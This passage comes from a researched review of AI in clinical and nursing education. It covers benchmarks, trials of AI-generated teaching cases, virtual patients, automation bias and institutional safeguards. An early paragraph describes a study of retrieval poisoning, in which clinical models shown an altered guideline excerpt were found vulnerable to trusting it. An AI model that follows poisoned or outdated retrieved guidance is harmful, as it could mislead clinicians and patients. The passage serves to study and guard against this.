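In the NOHARM tests, the four clinical tools that search medical sources made the fewest severe errors. They also lost less accuracy than general models when irrelevant details changed. However, these tools may also use different underlying models and hidden instructions, so the results don't isolate the effect of searching.

A June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* reached the opposite conclusion. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on two standard benchmarks and on 100 questions based on physicians' real queries. Peer reviewers objected that the general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training. The questions based on real queries avoid this problem, and physicians judged the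 answers without knowing which system wrote them. But MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi argues that this kind of ranking favours general models because they write more fluently.

OpenEvidence has called for a retraction, alleging serious flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers stand by their work. A later preprint favoured OpenEvidence, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers. The NOHARM results are more useful for checking a teaching case because they depend on whether an answer includes specific actions, not on how well it reads. Adam Rodman, a senior author of NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple questions, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

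With search, an answer also depends on the text the system finds. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (February 2026) showed models two excerpts from a guideline, one genuine and one altered, and asked which was more trustworthy. It covered 500 hospital scenarios and describes clinical models as vulnerable to altered guidelines. A school is more likely to have an old protocol in its shared folder than a sabotaged one, but a model may follow either. Removing old versions before connecting the folder to a model is a simple precaution.

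More careful prompts help some systems and harm others. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt with an example that encouraged complete answers improved the general models but made the clinical search tools worse, perhaps because these tools already had their own instructions. Maaz and colleagues cite evidence that precise prompting can significantly reduce hallucinations and omissions in newer models.

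A second check by another model can also help. In the NOHARM tests, general models gave safer advice when several were used together. Adding a person had more mixed results. Wu and colleagues gave 101 American physicians six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but scored lower than many AI systems alone. When they used the AI, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and often left out its good suggestions.

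The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Adding its good suggestions to their own plans would have produced better answers than either gave alone. A teacher can apply this by listing the essential actions for a case before asking the model for its own list, then checking every item that appears on only one list.

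## Do students learn as well, and do they notice errors?

Nobody has yet shown that students learn as well from AI-generated cases as from cases clinicians write about real patients. The most direct trial was too imprecise to answer the question. Virtual patients have helped students practise difficult conversations, but mostly in small studies that tested the students soon afterwards. The evidence on errors is more worrying, because many students follow wrong AI advice and feel more confident when they do.

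Two studies described earlier do not settle whether students learn as well from AI-generated material. The Chongqing study compared a staged case with a static one, and the Thessaloniki study asked students for ratings instead of testing them.

### Generated cases against clinicians' cases

Zuo, Fang and colleagues at Central South University in Changsha, China, ran an online non-inferiority trial in November and December 2025 with medical students in their third year or above and resident doctors (*Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records*, September 2026).

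The trial used five de-identified records of general surgery patients. Clinicians turned each record into a teaching case, and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a second case from the same record, keeping the diagnosis, the main clues and the level of difficulty. Nobody edited the model's text. If a draft failed review, the model wrote another. Three surgeons, all full professors, each had to approve every pair. These conditions favoured the generated cases, since most published projects give the model no source material.

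A survey platform randomly assigned 403 people to one set of cases or the other. They answered three multiple-choice questions on each case and then saw the correct answers with a short explanation. Afterwards, both groups took the same ten-question closed-book test. The researchers excluded 17 people who had finished in under five minutes or given uniform answers.

| Result | Clinicians' cases (192 people) | Generated cases (194 people) |
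|---|---|---|
| Final test, out of 10 | 4.95 | 4.61 |
| Scored 6 or more on the final test | 42.7% | 39.7% |
| Questions during the cases, out of 15 | 7.27 | 6.88 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.22 | 4.30 |

All of these differences could be due to chance. On the final test, the group with AI-generated cases scored 0.335 points lower (95% confidence interval, 1.006 points lower to 0.337 points higher).

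### Why the trial shows neither equivalence nor inferiority

Before the trial, the researchers decided that generated cases could be up to half a point worse and still count as non-inferior, so the whole confidence interval had to lie above −0.5. The interval reached down to −1.006, which means the generated cases might be a full point worse, and the trial did not demonstrate non-inferiority. It did not show that they were worse either, because the interval also included zero and small positive values, so they might be just as good or slightly better.

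The trial was too small because scores varied far more than the researchers had expected. They planned it with a standard formula:

people per group = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ margin²

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of success if the two sets of cases are equally good. The researchers assumed a standard deviation of 1.5:

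2 × 2.25 × 7.85 ÷ 0.25 = 141.3, or 142 people per group

The actual standard deviation was 3.35:

2 × 11.22 × 7.85 ÷ 0.25 = about 705 people per group

The spread of scores was a little over twice what the researchers had assumed, and because the sample size formula squares the spread, the trial needed five times as many people. With the number it had, the trial would have failed the test even if both groups had the same average score. To pass, the group with generated cases would have had to score about 0.17 points higher than the other group. If the two sets of cases were equally good, the trial had roughly a 31% chance of showing it.

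A standard deviation of 3.35 is very large for a ten-question test. It would have been 3.16 if every score from 0 to 10 had been equally common. The mix of third-year students and resident doctors probably explains part of the spread, and some participants may have rushed. A test beforehand would have let the researchers adjust for what people already knew. If scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.8, for instance, the adjustment would have reduced the required sample size to about 254 people per group.

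Without a pretest, the study also cannot show whether either group learned anything. The reported points per minute of reading suggest that participants read each case for only about a minute. If they learned little from either set, their scores would be similar regardless of the cases' quality. A third group that took the final test without seeing any cases would have revealed this. The half-point margin is also questionable, because Zuo and colleagues chose it as 5% of the total score and no research had established that a smaller difference is unimportant for learning.

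The two sets differed most clearly on emergencies. Participants rated the generated versions of the two most severe cases 0.54 points less realistic on a 5-point scale, and scored slightly lower on questions about them (by 0.21 points out of 3). This exploratory analysis covered only two cases, but it suggests extra caution with generated cases about critically ill patients. Participants could also partly tell the two sets apart. They judged the clinicians' cases to be real 81% of the time and the generated ones 51% of the time.

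### What students learn from virtual patients

Most research on AI virtual patients records what students thought of them. *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education*, a systematic review from May 2026, found 15 studies with 645 participants. Fourteen measured students' perceptions, seven measured performance, four measured communication skills and three measured clinical reasoning.

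Only three of the 15 studies were randomized trials, with 21, 26 and 20 participants. The results of all three favoured the virtual patients, for clinical decisions, eye histories and general medical histories. In trials this small, a few strong students can change the result considerably. Most of the studies in the review also involved a single session, when a new tool is most exciting.

Nursing has slightly larger trials. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Simulation for Nursing Education*, reviewed 19 studies with 1,253 participants, published between 2020 and 2025. Seven used generative AI, while others used older chatbots, manikins or virtual reality systems. The three randomized trials made quite different comparisons:

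- In Taiwan, 105 nursing students either talked to virtual pregnant women run by ChatGPT-4o through a headset or learned from videos and role-play.
- In a trial across six countries and regions, 44 nursing students tried both an AI patient and 360-degree clinical videos.
- In Turkey, 103 first-year nursing students practised breast self-examination in a simulation, with either an on-screen AI avatar or a standardized patient.

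In the Turkish exercise, the software scored each simulated examination against a checklist. Students who practised with the avatar did worse than those who practised with a standardized patient. This is unsurprising, since students can hardly learn a physical skill by talking to a screen. Jiang and colleagues found gains in knowledge and confidence about communication across the controlled studies, but inconsistent effects on complex physical skills. They found no long-term data on whether students kept their skills or used them with real patients.

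The best recent evidence on observed communication comes from a University of Rochester study in the United States, *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). It tested SOPHIE, an animated 60-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer. Between June and December 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 51 medical, nursing and physician assistant students and practising clinicians to spend 30 minutes either talking to SOPHIE and reading automated feedback or reading about the same skills.

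Everyone had a video conversation with a human actor before and after the training. The actor and four other raters scored each conversation, and those four did not know who had used SOPHIE or which conversation came first. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Skill | Reading group, before and after | SOPHIE group, before and after | Extra gain with SOPHIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to distress | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.51, 0.65 | 0.07 |
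| Explaining the outlook clearly | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.66, 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Asking about the patient's values | 0.49, 0.55 | 0.41, 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Overall | 0.59, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.09 |

The SOPHIE group's extra gains are larger than chance would readily explain, but they probably overstate the benefit. The group started lower on every skill and finished only 0.02 points ahead overall. When a group's first score is low by chance, its next score tends to be closer to the average, whatever happens in between.

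The reading group also had no practice. A student who rehearsed with a classmate for half an hour might have improved just as much, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from AI. All the testing happened on the same day.

In a separate measure of participants' opinions, SOPHIE users rated their own improvement at 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.83 in the reading group. They gave the feedback 4.7 but the patient's realism only 3.4, and some found her "creepy". SOPHIE used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, within a structure based on real cancer consultations. The results therefore apply to a carefully designed exercise and provide little evidence about free conversation with a current chatbot.

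### Feedback during a task and after it

The main difficulty with *Effects of ChatGPT-generated immediate feedback integrated into VR-based OSCEs* (Dai, Gong and Ma, 2026) is that a student can perform better with help without having learned anything. Between March and May 2025, 65 final-year nursing students in China completed two virtual-reality examination stations a week apart, one on pain after surgery and one on chest pain. Each student received feedback from a GPT-4 model at one station and none at the other.

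Students who received feedback scored 3.38 points higher for communication, on a scale from 10 to 50, than those who did not. Their share of correct key decisions was 3.91 percentage points higher, and they finished 47 seconds sooner. The examiners did not know which students had received feedback. Satisfaction was also 0.31 points higher on a 5-point scale.

However, students received the feedback during the scored station and could change what they were doing in response, so the scores reflect their performance with coaching. One prompt, to "re-evaluate whether all potential safety concerns have been addressed", was a strong hint that they had missed something.

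The crossover design also makes lasting learning harder to measure, because researchers leave a gap between the two conditions so that the effect of the first can fade. That makes sense for a drug, but a teacher wants the effect of feedback to last. It would be more useful to give some students feedback during practice and then have everyone complete a new station without it.

In *ChatGPT versus expert feedback on clinical reasoning questions*, Çiçek, Ülker and colleagues (2025) gave 129 first-year medical students three practice tests on urinary tract infections, with feedback from either ChatGPT or experts. Overall performance was comparable, but students with expert feedback did better on complicated cases. As in the Changsha trial, similar averages do not prove that the two methods are equally good.

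### When the AI is wrong

The most direct evidence about students comes from Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They randomized 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical placements. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One group had no help, another read correct AI-generated explanations, and a third read explanations that the researchers had deliberately made plausible but wrong. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*, reports these results:

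| Result | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence on a 3-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading option | 25% | 30% | 70% |

In the misled group, 91% of answers were wrong, and 70% of those matched the option the AI had promoted. These students therefore chose the AI's wrong answer about 64% of the time, compared with about 20% for students who saw no explanation. The most persuasive explanations drew 82% of students to the wrong answer.

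Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm novices more than correct ones help them. But it is odd that correct explanations didn't help, because students who so often chose the answer a wrong explanation supported should have followed a correct one about as often. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more clearly to a single option. The students also knew little about the questions, since 21% is about what they would score by guessing among five options. Students who know more may be harder to mislead.

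In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiography students interpreted images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. On these figures, AI feedback improves average accuracy if it is right more than about 42% of the time (9.6 ÷ (13.0 + 9.6)). In the study by Teng and colleagues, correct explanations added 2 points and misleading ones took away 12, so the AI would have to be right more than about 86% of the time.

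An average can hide the most serious mistakes, however, because it counts a missed case of sepsis the same as a trivial error. These calculations also cover only the answers students give with the AI's help, not what they remember afterwards.

### Doctors with AI training also follow wrong advice

Training does not reliably protect people from accepting AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

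Physicians who received advice with no planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

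These figures average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the whole difference came from those three, the unadjusted drop on them was about 23 points. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of useful help rather than the harm of bad advice. The trial could not separate the two because it had no group working without AI. It also had no untrained physicians, so the 20 hours of training may have reduced the damage without preventing it.

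Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right but reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Resistance to bad advice grew with clinical experience, which first-year nursing students lack.

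Even experienced people are less able to resist errors than they think. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, very experienced radiologists still lost a lot of accuracy, though far less than beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that generative models may mislead people more easily than older systems because they write so fluently, but it found no study testing this directly.

A wrong suggestion can also change how people interpret later evidence. In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (July 2026), an AI wrongly labelled some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. Their attitudes to AI made no difference. A student who practises with a case that exaggerates how well a drug works could likewise expect too much of it on a ward and judge it more effective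 than it is.

### Confidence is a poor guide

In the trial by Teng and colleagues, students' confidence rose by about the same amount whether the explanation they received was right or wrong. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those given wrong explanations were similarly confident in both. Their confidence therefore no longer helped them recognize when they might be mistaken.

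AI can make trainees more confident in a decision without changing it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (June 2026) studied radiology residents reading mammograms. After seeing the AI's assessment, they sometimes changed their classification and sometimes only their confidence in it. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

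Studies that report only confidence are of limited use. In a trial in Osaka, nurses with a guideline-based chat system were more confident, but the researchers did not assess accuracy. The nurses may have been right to feel more confident, or the system may have reassured them without making them more accurate.

### Do nursing students notice errors?

Nursing students notice some errors. Chinese undergraduates interviewed for *The strengths, weaknesses, opportunities, and threats of generative artificial intelligence* described outdated medicines in a generated nursing plan and references they could not find. One student asked about a complex case and got a recommendation for more exercise, followed in the next sentence by one for bed rest. In *Nursing Students' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a fourth-year student said she always checks generated text because it can look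 correct at first and later turn out to be wrong.

Interviews can only reveal the errors that students noticed. Most of the errors they describe are easy to spot because the text contradicts itself or differs from a textbook. A wrong but plausible dose would not stand out in this way. Experiments that measure how many nursing students detect wrong AI output are hard to find, so the best available evidence comes from medical students and doctors.

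In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, stayed the same for 94 and worsened for 26, more than a quarter of the 91 whose accuracy changed.

Students whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy worsened both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They apparently knew that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had helped. The weakest students gained the most, although they also had the most room to improve. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered the case without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case a second time.

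### Warnings and answering first

A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes has little effect on whether students accept its advice. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases that fitted two diagnoses equally well. After each student had chosen one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed only 15.3% of their choices without a warning and 15.9% with one. Those who saw the warning and kept their diagnosis were somewhat more likely to explain why they disagreed (60% against 51%), but the difference could be due to chance.

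These students followed the AI far less often than those in the trial by Teng and colleagues, probably in part because they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. They could then compare their own reasoning with its argument. The studies also differ in other ways, and because both diagnoses were defensible, students who switched were not necessarily making a mistake. Still, teachers can easily ask students to answer first.

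More specific warnings may work better. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified made-up tissue samples by colour with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 50 of 60 samples but always wrong on one type, and people adopted its error. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (April 2026) used a similar task with 175 university students. Some learned how often the AI was wrong, some how often it was right, and some neither. The warning about errors made students less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

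A stated error rate gives people a reason to look for mistakes, but they may ignore a standard disclaimer that appears under every answer. The tissue task also made checking easy because anyone could see which colour was more common, while a nursing student who doubts a dose has to know where to look it up.

### The worry about lost practice

If a model always suggests the diagnosis, students may never learn to work one out. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses three versions of this concern. Deskilling means losing a skill one already had, never-skilling means failing to develop it, and misskilling means learning it wrongly. Experienced nurses risk deskilling, while students risk the other two.

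It is reasonable to worry that trainees may accept fluent answers too early, but there is little evidence that they do. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (August 2026) warns of this, relying largely on opinion articles and surveys. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (October 2026) cites surveys in which most students use AI regularly, but cautions that these figures do not show dependence or impaired reasoning.

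Some evidence points the other way. Ong and colleagues describe a study by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of clinical placements. Students who engaged more with AI later reported understanding it better, and this understanding was associated with higher critical thinking scores. But the students rated themselves, and senior clinicians supervised them throughout. They also used AI tools for reading images and supporting decisions within the hospital's workflow, which is very different from asking a chatbot for homework answers.

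In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (March 2026), students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than students without one, and more accurately than the model alone. This is encouraging if clinicians will always have such help, but it does not show how well the same students could diagnose when the system is down, or whether they could recognise a wrong suggestion.

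To test whether students lose practice by using AI, researchers would have to let one group use it for a term, give another group the same cases without it, and then examine both groups without AI a few weeks later. A test on the same day mostly measures what students have just read.

### Using flawed output as an exercise

Students will encounter AI errors at work, so some educators want them to practise finding them while no patient is at risk. *Implementing Large Language Models to Support Misconception-Based Collaborative Learning* (January 2026) argues that medical training must explicitly teach people to detect and refute misinformation. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining basic teaching about AI with case practice and a teacher-led debriefing.

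Çiçek and colleagues' feedback trial gives some indirect support for this, since the students who had used ChatGPT were more critical of AI afterwards. But students can be critical of AI without being able to find its errors. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output and still followed bad advice, and in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* attitudes made no difference to how people behaved. None of these studies compared students who had practised checking with students who had not.

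Students may also remember the error from the exercise and forget the correction. A teacher can reduce this risk by giving them a trusted source and resolving every error before the session ends. For Margaret Doyle, the invented patient with low blood glucose, students could first write down what they would do and then compare a generated care plan with the hospital protocol. The plan might schedule her glucose recheck too late and leave out the handover to a doctor. Students who have made their own list are more likely to notice the missing handover.

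Each plan should contain plenty of correct statements, and some plans should contain no errors. Suppose 4 of 20 statements are wrong. A student who rejects all 20 finds every error but shows no judgement, while one who finds three and wrongly rejects one has checked the plan quite well. Teachers therefore need to count false alarms as well as missed errors. They can repeat the exercise a few weeks later with a different patient, because finding the same wrong glucose interval twice shows only that students remember the answer.

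## What safeguards do professional bodies and universities ask for?

American nursing associations want a person to remain responsible for what AI produces, and they want nurses and teachers to learn how it works. Most of their advice concerns patient care or students' use of AI, so it is little help with a case a teacher has just generated with AI. General simulation standards and individual universities' policies are more practical, but they leave each school to decide how many errors to accept.

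### Advice from nursing associations

The National League for Nursing addresses teachers most directly. In September 2025, it published a vision statement on AI with recommendations for deans, programme directors, teachers and the League itself. According to the League's *NLN Publishes New Vision Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Nursing Education*, it wants national standards for AI literacy among licensed nurses. These would separate basic knowledge, such as how AI works and what ethical problems it raises, from the skills nurses need to use it in clinical decisions. The League also urges teachers to take workshops, earn short credentials and work with data scientists. It wants schools to invest in AI learning platforms and simulation tools and to keep their curricula easy to revise.

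Training should help, because a teacher who knows that models generate fake references is more likely to check them. But the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that training can't replace a checking procedure. The National League for Nursing has started to add practical help, including an online course on using ChatGPT in nursing education. Its *NLN & Walden University Launch National Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announces an institute to prepare nurse educators and practitioners for AI. In June 2026, the League's *AI Resource Center* still listed its AI toolkit as "Coming Soon".

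The American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN) held an assembly on AI in July 2025 with 33 participants, representing 16 schools of nursing. AACN's *Examining the Potential of AI to Transform Nursing Education* (2025) summarises the talks, so it is closer to a conference record than a policy. Its list of ways to reduce risk includes faculty training, clear academic policies, lessons in validating AI output, and software that detects AI-written text. It also includes "human-in-the-loop" protocols and audits, but the list does not separate teaching from patient care, so it is unclear whether teachers should apply these two measures to their own materials.

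The speakers also warned that having only clinicians verify AI output is unreliable and could cause them to lose skills. They were discussing hospitals, but the warning fits teaching too, because doctors missed many planted errors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. A school that heeds this warning would add other protections to expert review, such as a trusted source text and a pilot with students.

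Several links in the report's section on governance carry a ChatGPT tag, which suggests that someone found those sources with the chatbot. The report also cites Wikipedia for the European Union's AI Act.

The American Academy of Nursing's position statement *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, which its board approved in February 2026, makes 13 recommendations, mostly about privacy law, medical devices, research funding and patient care. The Academy wants human oversight in every organisation's AI policies and regards AI literacy as something nurses maintain throughout their careers. It also wants health services to tell patients when AI contributes to diagnosis, triage or treatment planning, and to explain the system's purpose, training data, updates and known biases. A school could adapt this idea by labelling each generated case with the model, the date, the source text and the reviewers'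 names.

The American Nurses Association (2026) convened a think tank on April 22, 2026, and released its findings two weeks later. Among the main risks, it lists the lack of nursing-specific standards for evaluating and using AI tools "at the bedside, in education, or in leadership decision-making". The association plans to issue guardrails and produce a "playbook", which will give practical guidance on using AI, according to Pennic (2026). At its June 2025 assembly, the American Nurses Association (2025) had already called for nursing courses to cover bias, misinformation and accountability for AI-generated content.

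One of the think tank's principles would be hard to apply to generated cases. Pennic reports that participants considered "black box" systems incompatible with professional accountability, because nurses must understand how a system produces its output. Taken literally, this would rule out large language models, since nobody can fully explain why one wrote a particular sentence. Teachers can still trace each dose and threshold in a case to a guideline, which is probably more useful to them than an explanation of how the model works.

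### Simulation standards

Many simulation programmes follow the *Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice®*, ten standards from the International Nursing Association for Clinical Simulation and Learning (INACSL). INACSL revised four of them in 2025: professional integrity, facilitation, debriefing and prebriefing (preparing students before a simulation). The standard on simulation design, which matters most for AI-generated cases, dates from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

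INACSL's *Simulation Design* requires designers to consult both content experts and simulation specialists, plan how they will evaluate the simulation, and pilot it. These requirements still suit generated cases well because they apply regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. A school that follows the standard would already check a generated scenario more thoroughly than one teacher could in a quick reading.

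In *Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice® Facilitation*, DiGregorio, Todd and colleagues (2025) repeat the requirement for a pilot and make the facilitator responsible for the whole simulation. They also expect facilitators to give each group of students a consistent experience, including in how they deliver cues. AI virtual patients can easily undermine this consistency because their answers vary between conversations.

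The revised standard on integrity, *Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice® Professional Integrity* (Xavier, Quinn and colleagues, 2025), requires participants to keep scenario content confidential and restricts recordings of students to people with a legitimate educational interest. Neither this standard nor the one on facilitation contains a rule on AI, but a teacher who pastes an examination scenario or a student's transcript into a public chatbot could breach confidentiality, depending on the school's policy.

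Programmes can also apply for an endorsement, which requires evidence on the four revised standards (INACSL, 2025). Simulation design is not one of these standards, so an endorsement is weak evidence that a programme checks its cases well, although the facilitation standard does cover the pilot.

The Society for Simulation in Healthcare, an international association, has published more specific advice on AI. *Future Directions for Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Simulation-Based Healthcare Education* (Patel, Bajwa and colleagues, 2025) proposes that legislation require schools to evaluate AI simulation tools for educational accuracy, relevance and ethical compliance. Schools would reassess risks regularly, train staff and document decisions made with AI.

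The white paper also recommends that simulation staff and AI developers agree on measures such as speed and accuracy at the start, test the complete tool before launch, and keep adjusting it afterwards in response to users' experience. This process suits a virtual patient that a school builds with a company better than a single case that a teacher drafts in an ordinary chatbot without a developer to work with. Three of the paper's authors declare that they founded or co-founded companies, which is relevant to its advice that schools form partnerships with industry.

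### Two university policies

The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidelines* from TECHS, the simulation centre at Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center El Paso, require staff who prompt AI to generate teaching material to personally review and edit the output before it goes into a course. Staff must also state what AI generated and describe the prompt. The sample citation includes the version of ChatGPT, which is useful because error rates differ so much between models.

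The rule makes it easy to establish who was responsible for a faulty case. However, the person who wrote the prompt may be a poor sole reviewer. A teacher who mistakenly asks for a 30-minute glucose recheck will probably miss the same mistake in the draft. TECHS requires reviewers to have a solid grounding in bedside care, but not experience with the condition in the case.

TECHS lets students use AI only if the course director permits it for that activity. Students must identify the generated passages and quote their prompts, and those who don't may face a disciplinary review. TECHS also tells staff not to rely on AI detectors, because there is no strong evidence that they work, whereas the list from the AACN assembly recommends detection tools. TECHS's caution seems wiser, because a false accusation could seriously harm a student.

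The University of North Carolina School of Nursing focuses its guidelines on students' work. Teachers may prohibit AI or allow it for listed purposes, such as brainstorming or revising. If a course allows AI, students complete a form stating which tool they used, at what stage of the work they used it, and how they edited the output. The school treats a missing form as a declaration that the student used no AI.

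In its section on classroom and online learning, the school requires people to verify all AI-generated content "against peer-reviewed sources and nursing standards". This rule could also cover teachers' cases, but the school doesn't say who should check teaching material. It also tells students not to enter private or legally protected health information into public AI tools, and repeats the ban on patient data for clinical work. A teacher who bases a case on a real record should follow the same rule.

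The school follows its own advice on disclosure by noting at the end of the guidelines that it used ChatGPT to suggest policies for student use and to help combine the university's general rules with those for nursing.

### The safeguards compared

The middle column of this table covers teaching material, simulations and the staff who run them. The right-hand column covers advice about patient care, nurses in general or students' own work.

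| Safeguard | Teaching and simulation | Patient care, nurses in general or students' work |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review before use | TECHS: the author of the prompt reviews the output. UNC School of Nursing: verification against literature and nursing standards. INACSL: experts help design simulations. | American Academy of Nursing and Pennic: human oversight of AI in care |
| Disclosure of AI use | TECHS: staff describe the prompt. Patel and colleagues: schools document decisions made with AI. | American Academy of Nursing: patients are told. UNC School of Nursing and TECHS: students declare their use. |
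| No patient data in public tools | Patel and colleagues: compliance with privacy law, but no specific ban | UNC School of Nursing: explicit ban. AACN: students learn to protect patient information. |
| Bias checks | Patel and colleagues: continuous monitoring | AACN and American Academy of Nursing: audits or evaluation |
| Staff training | National League for Nursing, AACN, Patel and colleagues, UNC School of Nursing | American Nurses Association and American Academy of Nursing: AI literacy for nurses |
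| Monitoring after release | Patel and colleagues: regular risk assessments. INACSL: a plan for evaluation. | AACN and American Academy of Nursing: continued monitoring |
| Human decision on grades | DiGregorio and colleagues: the facilitator evaluates students, but with no rule on AI | No specific rule in the documents compared here |

Staff training is the most widely supported safeguard, perhaps because it is the easiest to agree on, while safeguards for grading have the least support. The facilitation standard is written on the assumption that a person evaluates students, but it doesn't specify whether that person may accept a score from an AI model, so schools need their own rule.

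The advice on bias also misses a problem specific to generated cases, which is that a set of them may contain a skewed mix of patients. Patel and colleagues name ABROCA, a statistical test that compares how accurately a model predicts the performance of different groups of students. It could help a school that uses AI to identify struggling students, but it would not reveal a skewed patient mix. Xavier and colleagues ask staff to consider the social circumstances relevant to each simulation, which would not reveal it either.

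In *Artificial Intelligence in Simulation-based Healthcare Education*, Samaraweera, Zaid and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of AI in simulation teaching and found too little attention to bias and data governance.

### Who reviews, against what source, and how many errors are acceptable?

TECHS specifies who must review generated teaching material, and the UNC School of Nursing specifies what to check AI-generated content against, but neither policy covers both. Neither sets an acceptable error rate or requires schools to count the errors that reviewers find, and nor do the AACN report, the Academy's position or the simulation society's white paper.

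UNC also allows such a broad choice of sources that they may conflict. For example, a journal article might support rechecking a patient's blood glucose after 10 minutes, while the local hospital's protocol requires 15. Both could count as acceptable sources, but students on placement will have to follow the protocol. A school should therefore decide which source takes priority and record that source's date.

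For the invented patient Margaret Doyle, a more complete rule might read:

A nurse who currently cares for people with diabetes, and who did not write the prompt, compares every dose, threshold and time in the case with the hospital's current protocol. The nurse then checks whether the case omits any steps in the protocol. A second teacher pilots the case with three students. The school records each correction and does not use the case until someone has resolved every error that could affect treatment. It repeats the check when the protocol changes or a model rewrites the case.

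This procedure specifies the reviewer's experience, the source and the condition for release. It also makes the reviewer look for omissions, which a general instruction to verify the content might not do. However, the extra work could use up much of the time the model saved. A school might reserve the full procedure for examinations and cases involving medicines, and require less for a communication exercise.

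### Flexible principles or measurable requirements?

One argument for flexible principles is that AI changes quickly. A school that based its rules on GPT-4o's mistakes in 2024 might now be guarding against errors that newer models rarely make and overlooking others. The American Academy of Nursing wants AI policies evaluated regularly so that they don't hold back innovation or weaken ethical standards. Patel and colleagues similarly recommend updating courses "as warranted".

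A procedure that is easy for a large university could be impossible for a small college. The university may have a pharmacist, a simulation team and a lawyer available, while the college may have one teacher for the whole course. Numerical limits can also create bad incentives. If a school rejected any case with more than two recorded errors, a busy reviewer would have a reason to stop looking after the second.

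The main weakness of flexible principles is that almost any practice can satisfy them. A school where three specialists compare a case with a guideline and a school where a teacher skims it before class could both truthfully report "human oversight". Patel and colleagues cite a review by Hagendorff of 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which often shared themes such as privacy and fairness but offered little accountability or technical detail. The white paper has some of the same weakness, since it calls for schools to evaluate accuracy without specifying how accurate a tool must be.

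The AACN assembly named measurement frameworks for responsible AI use among the challenges ahead. Measurement would show a school whether its checks work. If the school planted ten errors in draft cases and its reviewers found only four, it would know that it needed a better procedure, even if it fully complied with a policy that only requires review.

However, a maximum error rate is difficult to verify with the number of cases a school normally produces. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 20 cases contains a serious error, reviewers would have to check 59 randomly chosen cases and find no serious errors (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). For a limit of 1 in 100, they would need 299 cases. Both figures assume that reviewers never miss a serious error, which is hard to believe given the experiments on review. A national body could collect enough cases from many schools.

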